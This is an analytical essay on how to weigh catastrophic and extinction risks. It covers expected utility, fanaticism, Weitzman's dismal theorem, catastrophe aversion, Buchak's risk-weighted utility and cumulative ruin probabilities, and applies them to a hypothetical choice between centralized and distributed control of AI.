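The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so only the expected utility a policy gives each person matters. Consider two policies for a town of 100 people. The first carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, while the second kills exactly one person, picked at random. Each resident has a 1% chance of dying under either policy. If residents care only about their own survival, they are all indifferent between the two, so society must be indifferent too, even though only the first policy could wipe out the town. Large losses count for more only if individuals care about them, as the family in Schelling's example cared about grief.

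One objection is that a fair society might reasonably break the axioms. *Risk* gives an example from the economist Mark Machina, in which a mother with one treat and two children would rather toss a coin than choose which child gets it. No utilities for "Abbie gets it" and "Ben gets it" can explain this, because the coin toss can't be worth more than the better of the two outcomes. A more serious difficulty for ruin is that the theorem assumes a fixed set of people, so it provides no way to count people who will never be born because of an extinction.

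#### Many decisions

Averaging also keeps separate decisions consistent. Suppose one agency spends $10 million to remove a point of expected harm by guarding the central authority, while another could remove a point for $2 million by securing hospitals. Moving the first agency's $10 million to the second would add one point and remove five. A government avoids this waste by using the same price per point in every decision.

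Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, criticize a common regulatory tool, a line on a graph that limits how often accidents may kill N or more people. They argue that such limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions, and that minimizing expected disutility is better.

A more popular argument is that results get close to the average in the long run. This holds for the twenty sites, since a century gives 2,000 site-years and about 200 breaches, so the total loss will very probably be between 17 and 23 points. But the central authority will lose either nothing or 100 points, although its expected loss is 9.5. *Risk* describes an investor who repeatedly puts everything into startups that have a 20% chance of paying back tenfold. Each investment doubles the money on average, but after ten rounds the investor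 is almost certainly bankrupt. Supporters of expected utility can do without the long-run argument in such cases, because the axioms apply even to a choice made once.

### When future generations decide everything

In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner argued for applying cost-benefit analysis to threats such as asteroid strikes. This requires putting a price on human extinction, and he used $600 trillion, which he considered very conservative. At that price, a physics experiment with a one-in-ten-million chance per year of ending humanity has an expected cost of $60 million a year, which an official can weigh against the experiment's value.

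The expected harm of extinction is far larger if it includes everyone who would otherwise have lived. Bostrom estimated that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ more lives if it stays habitable for another billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. He concluded that people acting for the good of humanity should follow a rule of thumb he calls *maxipok*: maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Someone who thinks that never being born harms nobody would count only the people alive at the time and get a far smaller figure.

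Suppose an analyst in the 20-site example assigns ruin a harm of a billion points, and gives distributed defense a one-in-a-billion chance of ruin each year instead of none. This adds 1 point a year to its expected harm, five times the expected harm from all the ordinary site failures. Doubling or halving the breach rate now has little effect on the total, but raising the chance of ruin to one in a hundred million adds 10 points instead of 1. Nobody has enough evidence to tell those two probabilities apart. The calculation now compares two chances of ruin, and what is known about ordinary failures has almost no effect on the result.

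Philosophers call the general problem *fanaticism*. A fanatical rule will accept any certain loss, however large, to avoid a tiny probability of a sufficiently larger one. Many people think this is enough to show that something is wrong with the rule, but it is hard to reject fanaticism without also rejecting something plausible. Suppose a certain loss of a million lives is repeatedly made ten times larger and 1% less likely. Each step seems to make things worse. After 2,000 steps the probability is about two in a billion, but if every step made things worse and "worse than" is transitive, this gamble is worse than the certain loss of a million lives. Anyone who disagrees has to reject transitivity or say that at some step a 1% cut in the probability made up for a tenfold larger loss.

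This objection is weaker in the debate about AI than it might seem, because the probabilities in dispute are often not tiny. Some forecasters, for example, gave AI a 3% chance of causing extinction this century. The objection is stronger against someone who wants to reorganize a whole industry to reduce that chance by a billionth.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Posner's calculation needed a finite price and a known probability. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that expected harm can become unlimited when analysts can't learn the probabilities of the worst outcomes from experience. He called this result the *dismal theorem*.

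The basic idea can be shown with a list of disasters, each ten times as bad as the one before. If each is also a hundred times less likely, its contribution to expected harm is a tenth of the previous one, and the total settles down. If each is only five times less likely, the contributions double at every step and the total grows forever. Weitzman argued that ignorance can put us in the second situation:

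1. An analyst doesn't know how widely future outcomes could vary, and has to estimate this from a limited number of observations.
2. To allow for the uncertainty, the analyst averages over every spread that might be true, including very wide ones. This turns a bell curve into a *fat-tailed* distribution, whose extreme outcomes become less likely more slowly than exponentially.
3. As people get poorer, each extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable. In the standard formula its value is C^(−η), where C is consumption as a share of today's and η measures aversion to risk. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as today after a 90% fall in consumption, and 10,000 times as much after a 99% fall.
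4. Far enough into the tail, this value rises faster than the probability falls. The average value of an extra unit in the future is therefore infinite, and so is the amount of present consumption worth giving up to guarantee one.

More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number of them removes the problem.

When expected harm is infinite, the average in a simulation never settles, because it jumps each time the simulation draws a disaster larger than any before. Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, looked for signs of this by running three models 100,000 times each to estimate the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Two models had tails thin enough for a finite average. The third had tails too thick for one when it gave the distant future nearly as much weight as the present. Published estimates from many models were also consistent with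 the theorem.

The economist William Nordhaus suggests another check in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). He imagines a city deciding how far from a fault line people may build. Planning for the worst earthquake in a century might give a distance of 100 meters. If planning for the worst in a thousand or ten thousand years barely changes that distance, the city can settle on it. If the distance keeps growing, to 200 meters, then 400, then 1,000, no distance is best.

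#### Can a cap on harm solve it?

Nordhaus objects to the assumption that an extra unit of consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. This assumption implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even one in 10^1,000,000. This is another case of fanaticism, and he would avoid it by treating near-zero consumption as extremely bad rather than infinitely bad.

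In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) compares two distributions of global warming that both put the chance of exceeding 4.5°C at about 10%. The fat-tailed one puts the chance of exceeding 10°C at 4.1%, and the thin-tailed one at 0.7%. If there is no limit on how valuable an extra unit of consumption can become, its average value is 13 times its present value under the thin tail and infinite under the fat one. But if its value stops rising before warming gets close to 10°C, the average is higher under the thin tail, which makes moderately large warming more likely. So a fat tail doesn't always justify spending more on prevention than a thin one.

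Weitzman had already agreed that a cap removes the infinity, but argued that the answer then depends on where the analyst puts the cap. In Pindyck's own formula, moving the cap from 10°C to 20°C raises the average under the fat tail from about 13 to about 21. Weitzman himself set a minimum level of consumption, based on the price society would put on its own survival. We have no good way of choosing between one such price and another ten times higher, but the higher price lowers the minimum from about 1% of today's consumption to 0.1%. An extra unit of consumption at that minimum is then worth a million times what it is worth today, instead of ten thousand times.

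The 20-site example caps harm at 100 points, so its expected harm is finite. But it still has the problem Weitzman described, because raising the cap to 1,000 reverses the ranking.

#### Are the tails fat enough?

Fat tails produce an infinite average only if they are fat enough for the degree of risk aversion (η). Nordhaus examined falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and concluded that the theorem would apply only if η were at least 4, which is higher than economists usually find. But that assumes a tail exponent of 3 (a smaller exponent means a fatter tail). For collapses of more than 70%, he estimated an exponent of about 2.4, which lowers the threshold to 3.4. Pindyck gives 1.5 to 4 as the usual range for η, so the theorem is harder to dismiss than Nordhaus suggests. A global collapse could also be worse than those in the data, which are about single countries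 that could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it.

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the criticisms and found that only those aimed at the utility function held up. Some critics had argued that even if the first unit transferred to the future has infinite value, we shouldn't transfer everything, because the value falls as we transfer more. Millner replied that this assumes we can send wealth to the future with certainty. If policy can only change the odds of disaster, the value can again be infinite, even with moderate risk aversion. Under one set of climate assumptions, this happened when the coefficient of risk aversion, η, was above 1.5.

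He also found a problem with capping the harm to each person. When Harsanyi's method is used to combine many people's preferences, the total can be unlimited even though each person's utility has a limit. This can't happen with a finite number of people, because their limits add up to a finite total. But the finding shows that a few extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total, so an analyst can't find the right cap just by asking typical citizens what they would pay.

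### Several catastrophes at once

Even with finite harms and known probabilities, an analyst can go wrong by assessing one danger at a time. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, give an example with two future catastrophes, each certain to happen unless society prevents it. Each would halve consumption, and preventing each costs 35% of consumption, both now and later. Society would be willing to pay up to 40% to prevent either one, so both seem worth preventing. But the welfare scores, with η = 2, are:

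| Catastrophes prevented | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Neither | −5.00 |
| One | −4.62 |
| Both | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent one catastrophe and accept the other. Preventing the first leaves society with only 65% of its consumption, and the harm from giving up another 35% of that outweighs the benefit of preventing the second.

Other dangers also change the value of preventing a given catastrophe. In the same example, society would pay only 33% to prevent one catastrophe if the other didn't exist. When both exist, people expect to be poorer, so they value what they would save more highly and would pay 40% to prevent one. Yet they would pay only 60% to prevent both, not 80%. In his earlier paper, Pindyck imagined twelve catastrophes, each worth 10% of national income to prevent when considered alone. Paying that much for each would take 120% of national income, which is impossible.

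Starting with the worst catastrophe and working down the list isn't reliable either. Martin and Pindyck describe a case with three catastrophes in which the first is the best one to prevent if society can prevent only one, but the best plan overall is to prevent only the second and third. In general, an analyst has to compare every possible combination, and there are 1,024 combinations for ten catastrophes.

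The warning sign is that several projects each pass a cost-benefit test but together cost more than they are worth. An analyst who studies centralized AI control without considering pandemics and nuclear war could easily miss this. The 20-site example does not show it, because a point in that example counts the same however much society has already lost or spent. A country that already spends a third of its income on preventing other catastrophes should demand larger benefits from an expensive system of AI control than a country that spends nothing on them.

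## Adding a penalty for spread and for catastrophe

Ranking by expected harm treats a 0.1% chance of losing 100 points as no worse than a certain loss of 0.1 point. Many people would rather take the certain loss. They could add a penalty to the average for how widely the losses vary, or give large losses extra weight before averaging. In the 20-site example, centralized control has half the expected harm of distributed defense, but even a small penalty of either kind puts distributed defense ahead.

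### Spread and catastrophe

Suppose an accident at a factory would kill exactly ten people. A design change turns this into an even chance of five deaths or fifteen. The expected number is still ten, but the possible outcomes now lie on either side of it. Economists call this change a *mean-preserving spread*. Rheinberger and Treich define one risk as more catastrophic than another if it is a mean-preserving spread of the other. *Catastrophe aversion* is a preference for the less catastrophic risk, and *catastrophe acceptance* is the opposite preference.

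An equivalent definition uses a function g(x) for the badness of x deaths. The function is convex if each extra death adds at least as much badness as the one before. Risk A is then more catastrophic than risk B if they have the same mean and

E[g(A)] ≥ E[g(B)] for every convex g.

A common choice is g(x) = x^γ, where γ is the aversion exponent. An exponent above 1 gives large losses more weight than in proportion to their size, and an exponent below 1 gives them less. Sunstein's three problems, each with 200 expected deaths, show how much the exponent matters.

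| Problem | Standard deviation | Score at γ = 0.84 | γ = 1 | γ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 deaths for certain | 0 | 86 | 200 | 340 |
| 50% chance of 400 deaths | 200 | 77 | 200 | 364 |
| One-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths | 200,000 | 9 | 200 | 1,350 |

Each problem is a mean-preserving spread of the one above it. Sunstein would deal with the bottom one first, which fits an exponent above 1, whereas someone with an exponent of 0.84 would deal with it last.

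Variance is a single number, so it can rank any two risks with the same mean. The spread criterion leaves some pairs unranked, because people with different convex functions can disagree about them. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, give an example with three people. In the first situation, there is a 75% chance that exactly two of them die and a 25% chance that nobody does. In the second, there is a 12.5% chance that all three die, a 31% chance that two do, a 50% chance that one does and a 6% chance that nobody does. The expected number of deaths is 1.5 in both. Ranking by lower variance favors the second situation (0.625 against 0.75), even though only the second can kill everyone, which would mean extinction if these were the last three people on Earth.

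### How little aversion reverses the ranking

The two arrangements in the 20-site example have different expected harms, so neither is a mean-preserving spread of the other. If each site had a 5% chance of a breach instead of 10%, both arrangements would have an expected harm of 0.1 point a year, and anyone with any aversion to catastrophe would choose distributed defense. With the original 10%, the choice depends on how strong that aversion is.

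One way to express its strength is to add κ standard deviations to the mean. The standard deviation of a year's losses is 100 × √(0.001 × 0.999) = 3.16 points under centralized control and √20 × 0.1 × √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.134 under distributed defense. The scores are equal when

0.1 + 3.16κ = 0.2 + 0.134κ,

which gives κ ≈ 0.033. Any larger κ favors distributed defense. Rheinberger and Treich describe a safety rule of this form with κ above 1, or at least thirty times the break-even value.

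The rule has two serious faults, though. First, the standard deviation penalizes good surprises as well as bad ones. Suppose a guaranteed loss of 10 points becomes a 99% chance of losing 10 and a 1% chance of losing nothing. Nobody could be worse off, but with κ = 1 the score rises from 10 to about 10.9. Second, the result depends on the accounting period. Over a century, the break-even κ in the 20-site example is 0.37 instead of 0.033, although the arrangements are the same. This is because expected losses from the sites grow in proportion to time, while standard deviations grow more slowly.

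The exponent γ avoids both faults if the analyst applies it to each failure separately. The analyst raises each loss to the power γ, multiplies it by the failure's probability and adds up the results. For one year, the total is 0.001 × 100^γ for centralized control and 2 × 0.1^γ for distributed defense.

| γ | Centralized control | Distributed defense |
|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.048 | 0.289 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
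| 1.1 | 0.158 | 0.159 |
| 1.2 | 0.251 | 0.126 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.02 |

The ranking reverses at γ ≈ 1.10, or at 1.11 over a century. Applying the exponent to each year's total, so that two breaches in one year count as a single larger loss, raises the break-even only to about 1.12.

Common causes also make little difference here, because even a failure of every site means a loss of only 2 points. If all twenty sites always fail together, with a 10% chance each year, the break-even values rise to κ ≈ 0.039 and γ ≈ 1.18. A common cause that could do far more damage would matter much more, but the example assumes there is none.

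### What people choose

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones, even if the small ones did much more harm in total. Rheinberger and Treich reviewed studies that asked people to choose between risks to other people's lives. Of the 19 results they list, 13 show the opposite preference (catastrophe acceptance), three show catastrophe aversion and three are mixed.

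Baruch Fischhoff offered people a choice between certain deaths and a gamble, with between 100 and 100,000 lives at stake. At least 70% chose the gamble in every version. Paul Slovic and colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70% chose to reduce the single-death accidents, even though reducing the large ones would have cut expected deaths by 10%. When Michael Jones-Lee and Graham Loomes asked 222 people about the London Underground, 67% thought that 25 to 30 deaths in separate accidents were worse than the same number in one accident, while 20% thought the single accident was worse.

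Other studies are harder to interpret. Robin Keller and Rakesh Sarin asked people to imagine a public health officer with too little serum for 100 islanders. Sharing it equally would leave everyone with a 10% chance of dying. Giving it all to the 50 northerners would leave them with a 5% chance and the southerners with 15%. Ten people would die on average either way, and 52 of the 53 participants chose to share. Sharing is slightly more catastrophic, with a standard deviation of 3.00 deaths instead of 2.96, but it is unlikely that anyone chose it for that reason. When Keller and Sarin asked which option was fairer, the answers matched the choices almost perfectly.

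The contrary evidence is also mixed. In *Technical Note—Equity and Public Risk* (1982), Hammerton and colleagues reported that most people were averse to catastrophe. Of the 118 people they asked, 100 chose one certain death in a group of 100 over a separate 1% risk for each member. But when Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the separate risks. Hubert and colleagues found strong aversion to catastrophe among 22 senior French officials, who may have been thinking about their own responsibility for local safety. Itaoka and colleagues found aversion to catastrophe for nuclear accidents, which people dread more than car crashes.

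Wording also affects whether people choose a certain result or a gamble. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people and asked participants to choose between a program with a certain result and a gamble with the same expected result. When they described the results as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result, but only 22% did when they described the same results as deaths. The political scientist James Druckman later mentioned both the deaths and the lives saved, and 43% chose the certain result.

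The exponent of 0.84 comes from Rheinberger's own experiment, in which participants chose between road-safety policies that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people died in each. At that exponent, distributed defense scores about six times as bad as centralized control in the 20-site example, instead of twice as bad. Some participants said that a planner should answer for repeated small accidents but that a rare large one was bad luck. An AI regulator could hardly blame bad luck if the rare large accident was a foreseeable result of putting everything under one authority.

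#### From road accidents to extinction

Most of these studies involved fewer than 1,000 people at risk, and all of the choices about lives were hypothetical. Rheinberger's road-safety policies involved one to six deaths a year. If the same exponent applied to the death of eight billion people, each death would count about a fortieth as much as a death in an accident that killed one person, which few people would defend as a moral principle.

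A study by Sunstein that used up to 200 million deaths also found catastrophe acceptance, so small numbers are not the whole explanation. But people may be unable to respond in proportion to such large numbers, because each additional death makes less of an impression as the total grows, an effect psychologists call *psychophysical numbing*. If that is the cause, the answers reflect a limit of human feeling more than a considered judgment about extinction. The studies also left out the permanence of ruin. They are therefore poor evidence about how much weight to give ruin, although they are good evidence against the claim that the public demands extra protection from every large accident.

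A person may also dislike a catastrophe for reasons other than its size. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, compares three risks to 1,000 people:

- Each person has a separate one-in-a-thousand chance of dying.
- There is a one-in-ten chance that everyone will face a 1% chance of dying.
- There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that everyone will die.

In all three cases, each person has the same chance of dying and one person dies on average, but the standard deviations are about 1, 3 and 32 deaths. Someone could dislike the last risk because so many people might die, or because a single event decides everyone's fate and nobody can do anything about it. Linnerooth-Buyer thinks the second reason may be easier to defend. Penalizing large numbers of deaths seems to imply that a life is worth more if others die at the same time, and critics argue that officials should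 simply save as many people as they can. A dislike of shared fates would count against a central AI authority even if its failures were small, but also against twenty sites that all depended on the same software.

### Equal risks and shared fates

Spreading danger evenly among people can make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose one of two workers is certain to die and the other is safe, so exactly one dies. If each instead has an independent 50% chance of dying, they share the risk equally, but there is a 25% chance that both die. In *Equity and Public Risk* (1980), Ralph Keeney proved that this conflict is general when the risks are independent. A planner who judges outcomes only by the number of deaths and wants equal risks must prefer the more catastrophic distribution.

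Bernard and colleagues extended the result to connected risks. Suppose one person has a 50% chance of dying and another has an independent 25% chance, so the chance that both die is 12.5%. A policy then changes each person's chance to 37.5%. If the policy also ensures that they never die together, the risk is fairer and less catastrophic, but if they always die together, the chance of losing both triples to 37.5%. In general, equalizing two people's risks makes the distribution more catastrophic unless it also reduces the correlation between those risks enough.

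Their practical example is a car navigation system that narrows the gap between good and bad drivers but contains a bug that could crash every car on the same day. Giving twenty hospitals the same AI defenses could likewise make the weakest hospitals safer but expose all twenty to a common cause of failure.

Economists use a *social welfare function* to combine individual outcomes into a judgment about society. Rheinberger and Treich test several of these functions on three situations involving two people. Under "shared fate", a coin toss decides whether both live or both die. Under "random victim", the coin decides which one dies. Under "fixed victim", the same person dies whatever the coin shows. One person dies on average in each situation.

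| Social welfare function | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian: add up everyone's utility | All equal |
| Extra weight for people with worse prospects | Shared fate and random victim equal; fixed victim worse |
| Extra weight for people who end up worse off | All equal |
| Fleurbaey's function, which penalizes unequal outcomes | Shared fate best; the others equal |
| Bommier and Zuber's function, with ε above 0 | Shared fate worst; the others equal |

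The first three are neutral about catastrophe because they don't distinguish a shared fate from a random victim. Standard cost-benefit analysis is also neutral, since it multiplies the expected number of deaths by a fixed value per life. Marc Fleurbaey's function favors a shared fate because such a fate creates no inequality between survivors and victims.

Bommier and Zuber's function is the only one in the table that is averse to catastrophe. If a living person has a utility of 1 and a dead one 0, having one survivor is worth 1 and having two is worth 2 − ε. Losing the last survivor is therefore worse than losing the second-to-last, as someone worried about extinction would want. But the function also makes the value of saving a person depend on how many others are alive. An official who used it to choose between two hospital policies would have to know how people were faring in places that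 neither policy affected. Many economists object to this, but the objection is weaker for extinction, where the number of survivors is the main concern.

### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

The philosopher Lara Buchak takes a different approach, which leaves the value of each outcome alone and changes the weight on its probability. To calculate *risk-weighted expected utility*, start with the worst outcome, which is the least a person can get. Then add each improvement on it, multiplied by a weight that depends on the chance of doing at least that well. With utilities ordered from worst (u₁) to best,

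REU = u₁ + r(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

where P₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and so on. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement counts as 25%, so a coin toss between 0 and 100 is worth only 25. More generally, r(p) = p^k describes a risk-averse person when k is above 1.

This kind of aversion protects against rare disasters less than one might expect. Raising k to 2 only roughly doubles the weight on a very small chance of the worst outcome. In the 20-site example, the yearly harm is then 0.20 point for centralized control and 0.27 for distributed defense, so centralized control still does less harm. The ranking reverses only at k ≈ 3.2, and a person that cautious would take 11 points for certain over a coin toss to win 100. By comparison, an exponent γ of 2 makes centralized control 500 times worse.

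The break-even k also falls to about 2.3 if the analyst evaluates a whole century at once. Rachael Briggs has criticized the theory on related grounds, arguing that parts of a plan have no stable value of their own, which makes it harder to break a large decision into small ones. Buchak replies in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* that people can still simplify their decisions in natural ways, but accepts that the theory has drawbacks.

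#### When extinction is not the worst outcome

Greater aversion to bad outcomes does not necessarily make a person more eager to prevent extinction. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) applies Buchak's theory to a model in which something worse than extinction could happen. Humanity has a one-in-100,000 chance of a very long and happy future. It has a one-in-ten-million chance of an equally long future that is as bad as the happy one is good, perhaps with most people enslaved by a small oligarchy. By far the most likely future is mediocre or fairly short, and there is a 1% chance of extinction within a century.

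Preventing extinction makes both extreme futures slightly more likely. Expected utility clearly favors preventing it, since the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. But with k = 1.5, the weight on the happy future falls from one in 100,000 to about one in 32 million, while the weight on the miserable future rises from one in ten million to about one in 6.7 million. The miserable future now outweighs the happy one, so extinction ranks above survival. This is only moderate risk aversion, since someone with k = 1.5 would value a 50% chance of 100 at about 35.

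Pettigrew argues that even people who are not risk-averse may have to make risk-averse choices for others. In his example, eight climbers are roped together, and their leader must decide without consulting them whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. Five of them would choose to go on and three to turn back. He thinks the leader should turn back, because a decision that could seriously harm people should give extra weight to the more cautious among them.

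He does not recommend working toward extinction. He notes that many readers will take the conclusion as evidence against the moral assumptions behind it, and he stays neutral. The conclusion also depends on his numbers. If the miserable future were a thousand times less likely than the happy one, instead of a hundred times, k = 1.5 would favor preventing extinction. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* raises two further objections. What we do now affects who will exist and how they will feel about risk, so there is no fixed group of future people whose caution we could respect. And even a very risk-averse person might do better to make a miserable future less likely than to bring about extinction.

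That last objection applies to AI. Centralized control might lower the chance of extinction but raise the chance of permanent tyranny, and a risk-averse person could then reject it even though it makes survival more likely. The 20-site example can't show this because it gives every kind of ruin the same 100 points. An analyst who thinks permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction needs a separate figure for each. Reducing the chance of tyranny, for example by dividing control of the model's weights among several governments, may then be worth more than a further reduction in the chance of extinction.

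### Growth against the risk of extinction

So far the comparison has counted only harms, but the two arrangements might also differ in how quickly people get the benefits of AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction those benefits could justify. His simplest model uses illustrative figures: AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of extinction.

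Using AI for another year is worthwhile as long as the chance of extinction, multiplied by the value of a year of life, is no more than the extra growth. In the United States a year of life is worth about six times a person's annual consumption. The expected loss is therefore 6% of consumption at first, against a gain of 10%. As people get richer, staying alive matters more to them in comparison with extra consumption. People should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their consumption. How soon that happens depends on η, the measure of risk aversion in Weitzman's theorem. (Jones calls it γ, but it applies to consumption and is not the aversion exponent for losses.)

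| η | Years of using AI | Growth in consumption | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

If the chance of extinction is 2% a year instead of 1%, people shouldn't use AI at all for any of these values, because the expected loss is 12% of consumption from the start.

In a second model, society faces the risk of extinction only once, when it adopts AI. With η = 2, adoption is worthwhile if that risk is below 4.9%. Even if AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, the limit would rise only to 7.1%, because the benefit of consumption is capped. But if AI also halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, the limit with 10% growth would be 29%. This is because longer lives, unlike extra consumption, don't lose their value as people get richer.

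This caution doesn't depend on an aversion to catastrophe. Jones points out that his model treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because each person has the same chance of dying. Many people think extinction is worse, and they would set lower limits. Even without this extra aversion, Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if the welfare of future generations counts for nothing. He calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person.

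### Counting aversion twice

Someone who thinks extinction is especially bad can assign more points to ruin, choose an exponent above 1, or give more weight to the worst outcomes. Doing more than one of these for the same reason exaggerates how bad they think extinction is.

Suppose an analyst raises the cost of ruin from 100 to 1,000 points because extinction would also prevent future generations from living. Centralized control then has five times the expected harm of distributed defense. If the analyst instead leaves ruin at 100 points and uses γ = 1.1, the two arrangements are almost equal. Doing both makes centralized control about 12.6 times as bad. If the analyst chose the exponent because "extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths", doing both counts future generations twice.

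The mistake is easy to make with utilities. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, an outcome's utility comes from the gambles a person would accept to get or avoid it, so it already reflects that person's attitude to risk. Raising a loss of utility to the power 1.1 therefore counts risk aversion twice. Points that measure only deaths or dollars don't have this problem.

Buchak's theory can separate risk aversion from utility because it measures utility differently, by comparing the trade-offs people make between outcomes. It has separate measures for how good an outcome is, how likely it is and how much the worst cases matter. Pettigrew once proposed new utilities that would include the weight given to the worst cases, so that risk-weighted choices would become ordinary expected-utility choices. Buchak objects that the new numbers make little sense. In one of her examples, outcomes with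 utilities of 3, 5 and 6 become 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome gets the lowest number. Even under Pettigrew's proposal, an analyst who used the new utilities would have to remove the old weights, because the utilities would already include the risk aversion.

An analyst should therefore write down what the 100 points for ruin already include before choosing κ, γ or r. If the points cover the lost future, the grief and the impossibility of recovery, a further penalty needs another justification, such as an objection to letting one event decide everyone's fate.

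## Setting a limit on the probability of ruin

A large enough benefit can make up for a higher chance of ruin under both expected harm and the penalties for spread. A government that refuses this trade could rule out any arrangement whose chance of ruin exceeds a limit, such as 1% in a century, whatever its other advantages. To apply the limit, it has to know how a small yearly chance adds up over time.

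### How a yearly chance adds up

If an arrangement has the same chance p of ruin every year, it survives T years in a row with probability (1 − p)ᵀ. The chance that ruin happens at some point in those T years is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ

| Yearly chance of ruin | In 10 years | In 100 years | In 1,000 years | Passes half after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 6,931 years |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | 693 years |
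| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 99.996% | 69 years |

The middle row shows the central authority from the 20-site example. To meet a limit of 1% in a century, it would have to cut its yearly chance of failure from 0.1% to about 0.01%. By the rule of three, showing this from its record alone would take about 30,000 years without a failure.

Distributed defense has no chance of ruin over any period, but only because the example assumes this. If some common cause could destroy everything, centralized control would have the lower chance of ruin whenever that cause had more than a 0.1% chance of occurring each year. The number of ordinary breaches doesn't affect this comparison.

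### Is ruin certain in the end?

If the yearly chance of ruin is above zero and never changes, the chance of surviving shrinks toward zero, so ruin is certain eventually. Nassim Taleb uses this result to argue for precaution, as opponents of nuclear weapons did long before him. The novelist and scientist C. P. Snow concluded in 1960 that nuclear war within a decade was "a mathematical certainty".

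The political scientist Joseph Nye disputes this reasoning in Diplomatic Courier's *Is Nuclear War Inevitable* (2022). He points out that the danger in one year can change the danger in the next, and that nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban Missile Crisis had made it so likely in 1962. He also cites a calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war is 1% this year and falls by a fifth each year, the total chance for all time is only about 5%.

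The same thing happens in the 20-site example if the authority's chance of failure starts at 0.1% and falls by a tenth each year. The yearly chances (0.1%, 0.09%, 0.081% and so on) add up to 0.1% ÷ 0.1 = 1%, so the chance that the authority ever fails is just under 1%. In general, ruin is certain only if the yearly chances add up to infinity or one of them is 100%.

Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) show in *The Probability of Nuclear War* that cutting the annual risk by the same proportion every year keeps the total probability of ruin below 100%. But if that proportion itself shrinks at a constant rate, ruin is still certain eventually.

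| How the yearly chance changes, starting from 0.1% | Chance of ruin for all time |
|---|---|
| Stays the same | 100% |
| Falls by 10% every year | 1% |
| Falls by 10%, then 9%, then 8.1%, and so on | 100%, because it levels off at about 0.036% a year |
| Is 0.1% divided by the number of the year | 100%, but it takes about 10³⁰⁰ years to pass half |

A limit on the probability of ruin needs to cover a set period, such as a century. Knowing that ruin is certain eventually is not much use, as the last row shows, because an arrangement that will probably fail within 10³⁰⁰ years should not be rejected for that reason.

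The annual risk can also rise, for example as more capable systems attract more thieves. If the authority's annual chance of failure starts at 0.1% and grows by a tenth each year, the cumulative chance of failure passes 50% after 45 years, compared with 693 years if the annual chance stays at 0.1%.

The total risk therefore depends on whether centralized control is temporary. An authority with a 0.1% chance of failure each year has a total chance of about 1% if it closes after ten years, compared with about 10% over a century. But if there is a 5% chance that it never gives up its power, and its permanent rule would count as ruin, the ten-year total rises to about 6%. Whatever replaces the authority also carries some risk, so temporary control makes sense mainly if the world will be better protected in ten years than it is now, for example because defenders have had time to patch their software.

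### Limits in other industries

Regulators of dangerous industries usually limit both *individual risk* and *societal risk*. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) defines the first as the annual probability that a single person dies, and the second as the probability of an event with many deaths.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) gives examples of numerical limits. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents a safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants nuclear plant accidents to add no more than 0.1% to nearby people's existing risk of dying promptly in other accidents.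 *Why De Minimis?* (Adler, 2007) puts this limit at one in 2 million a year.

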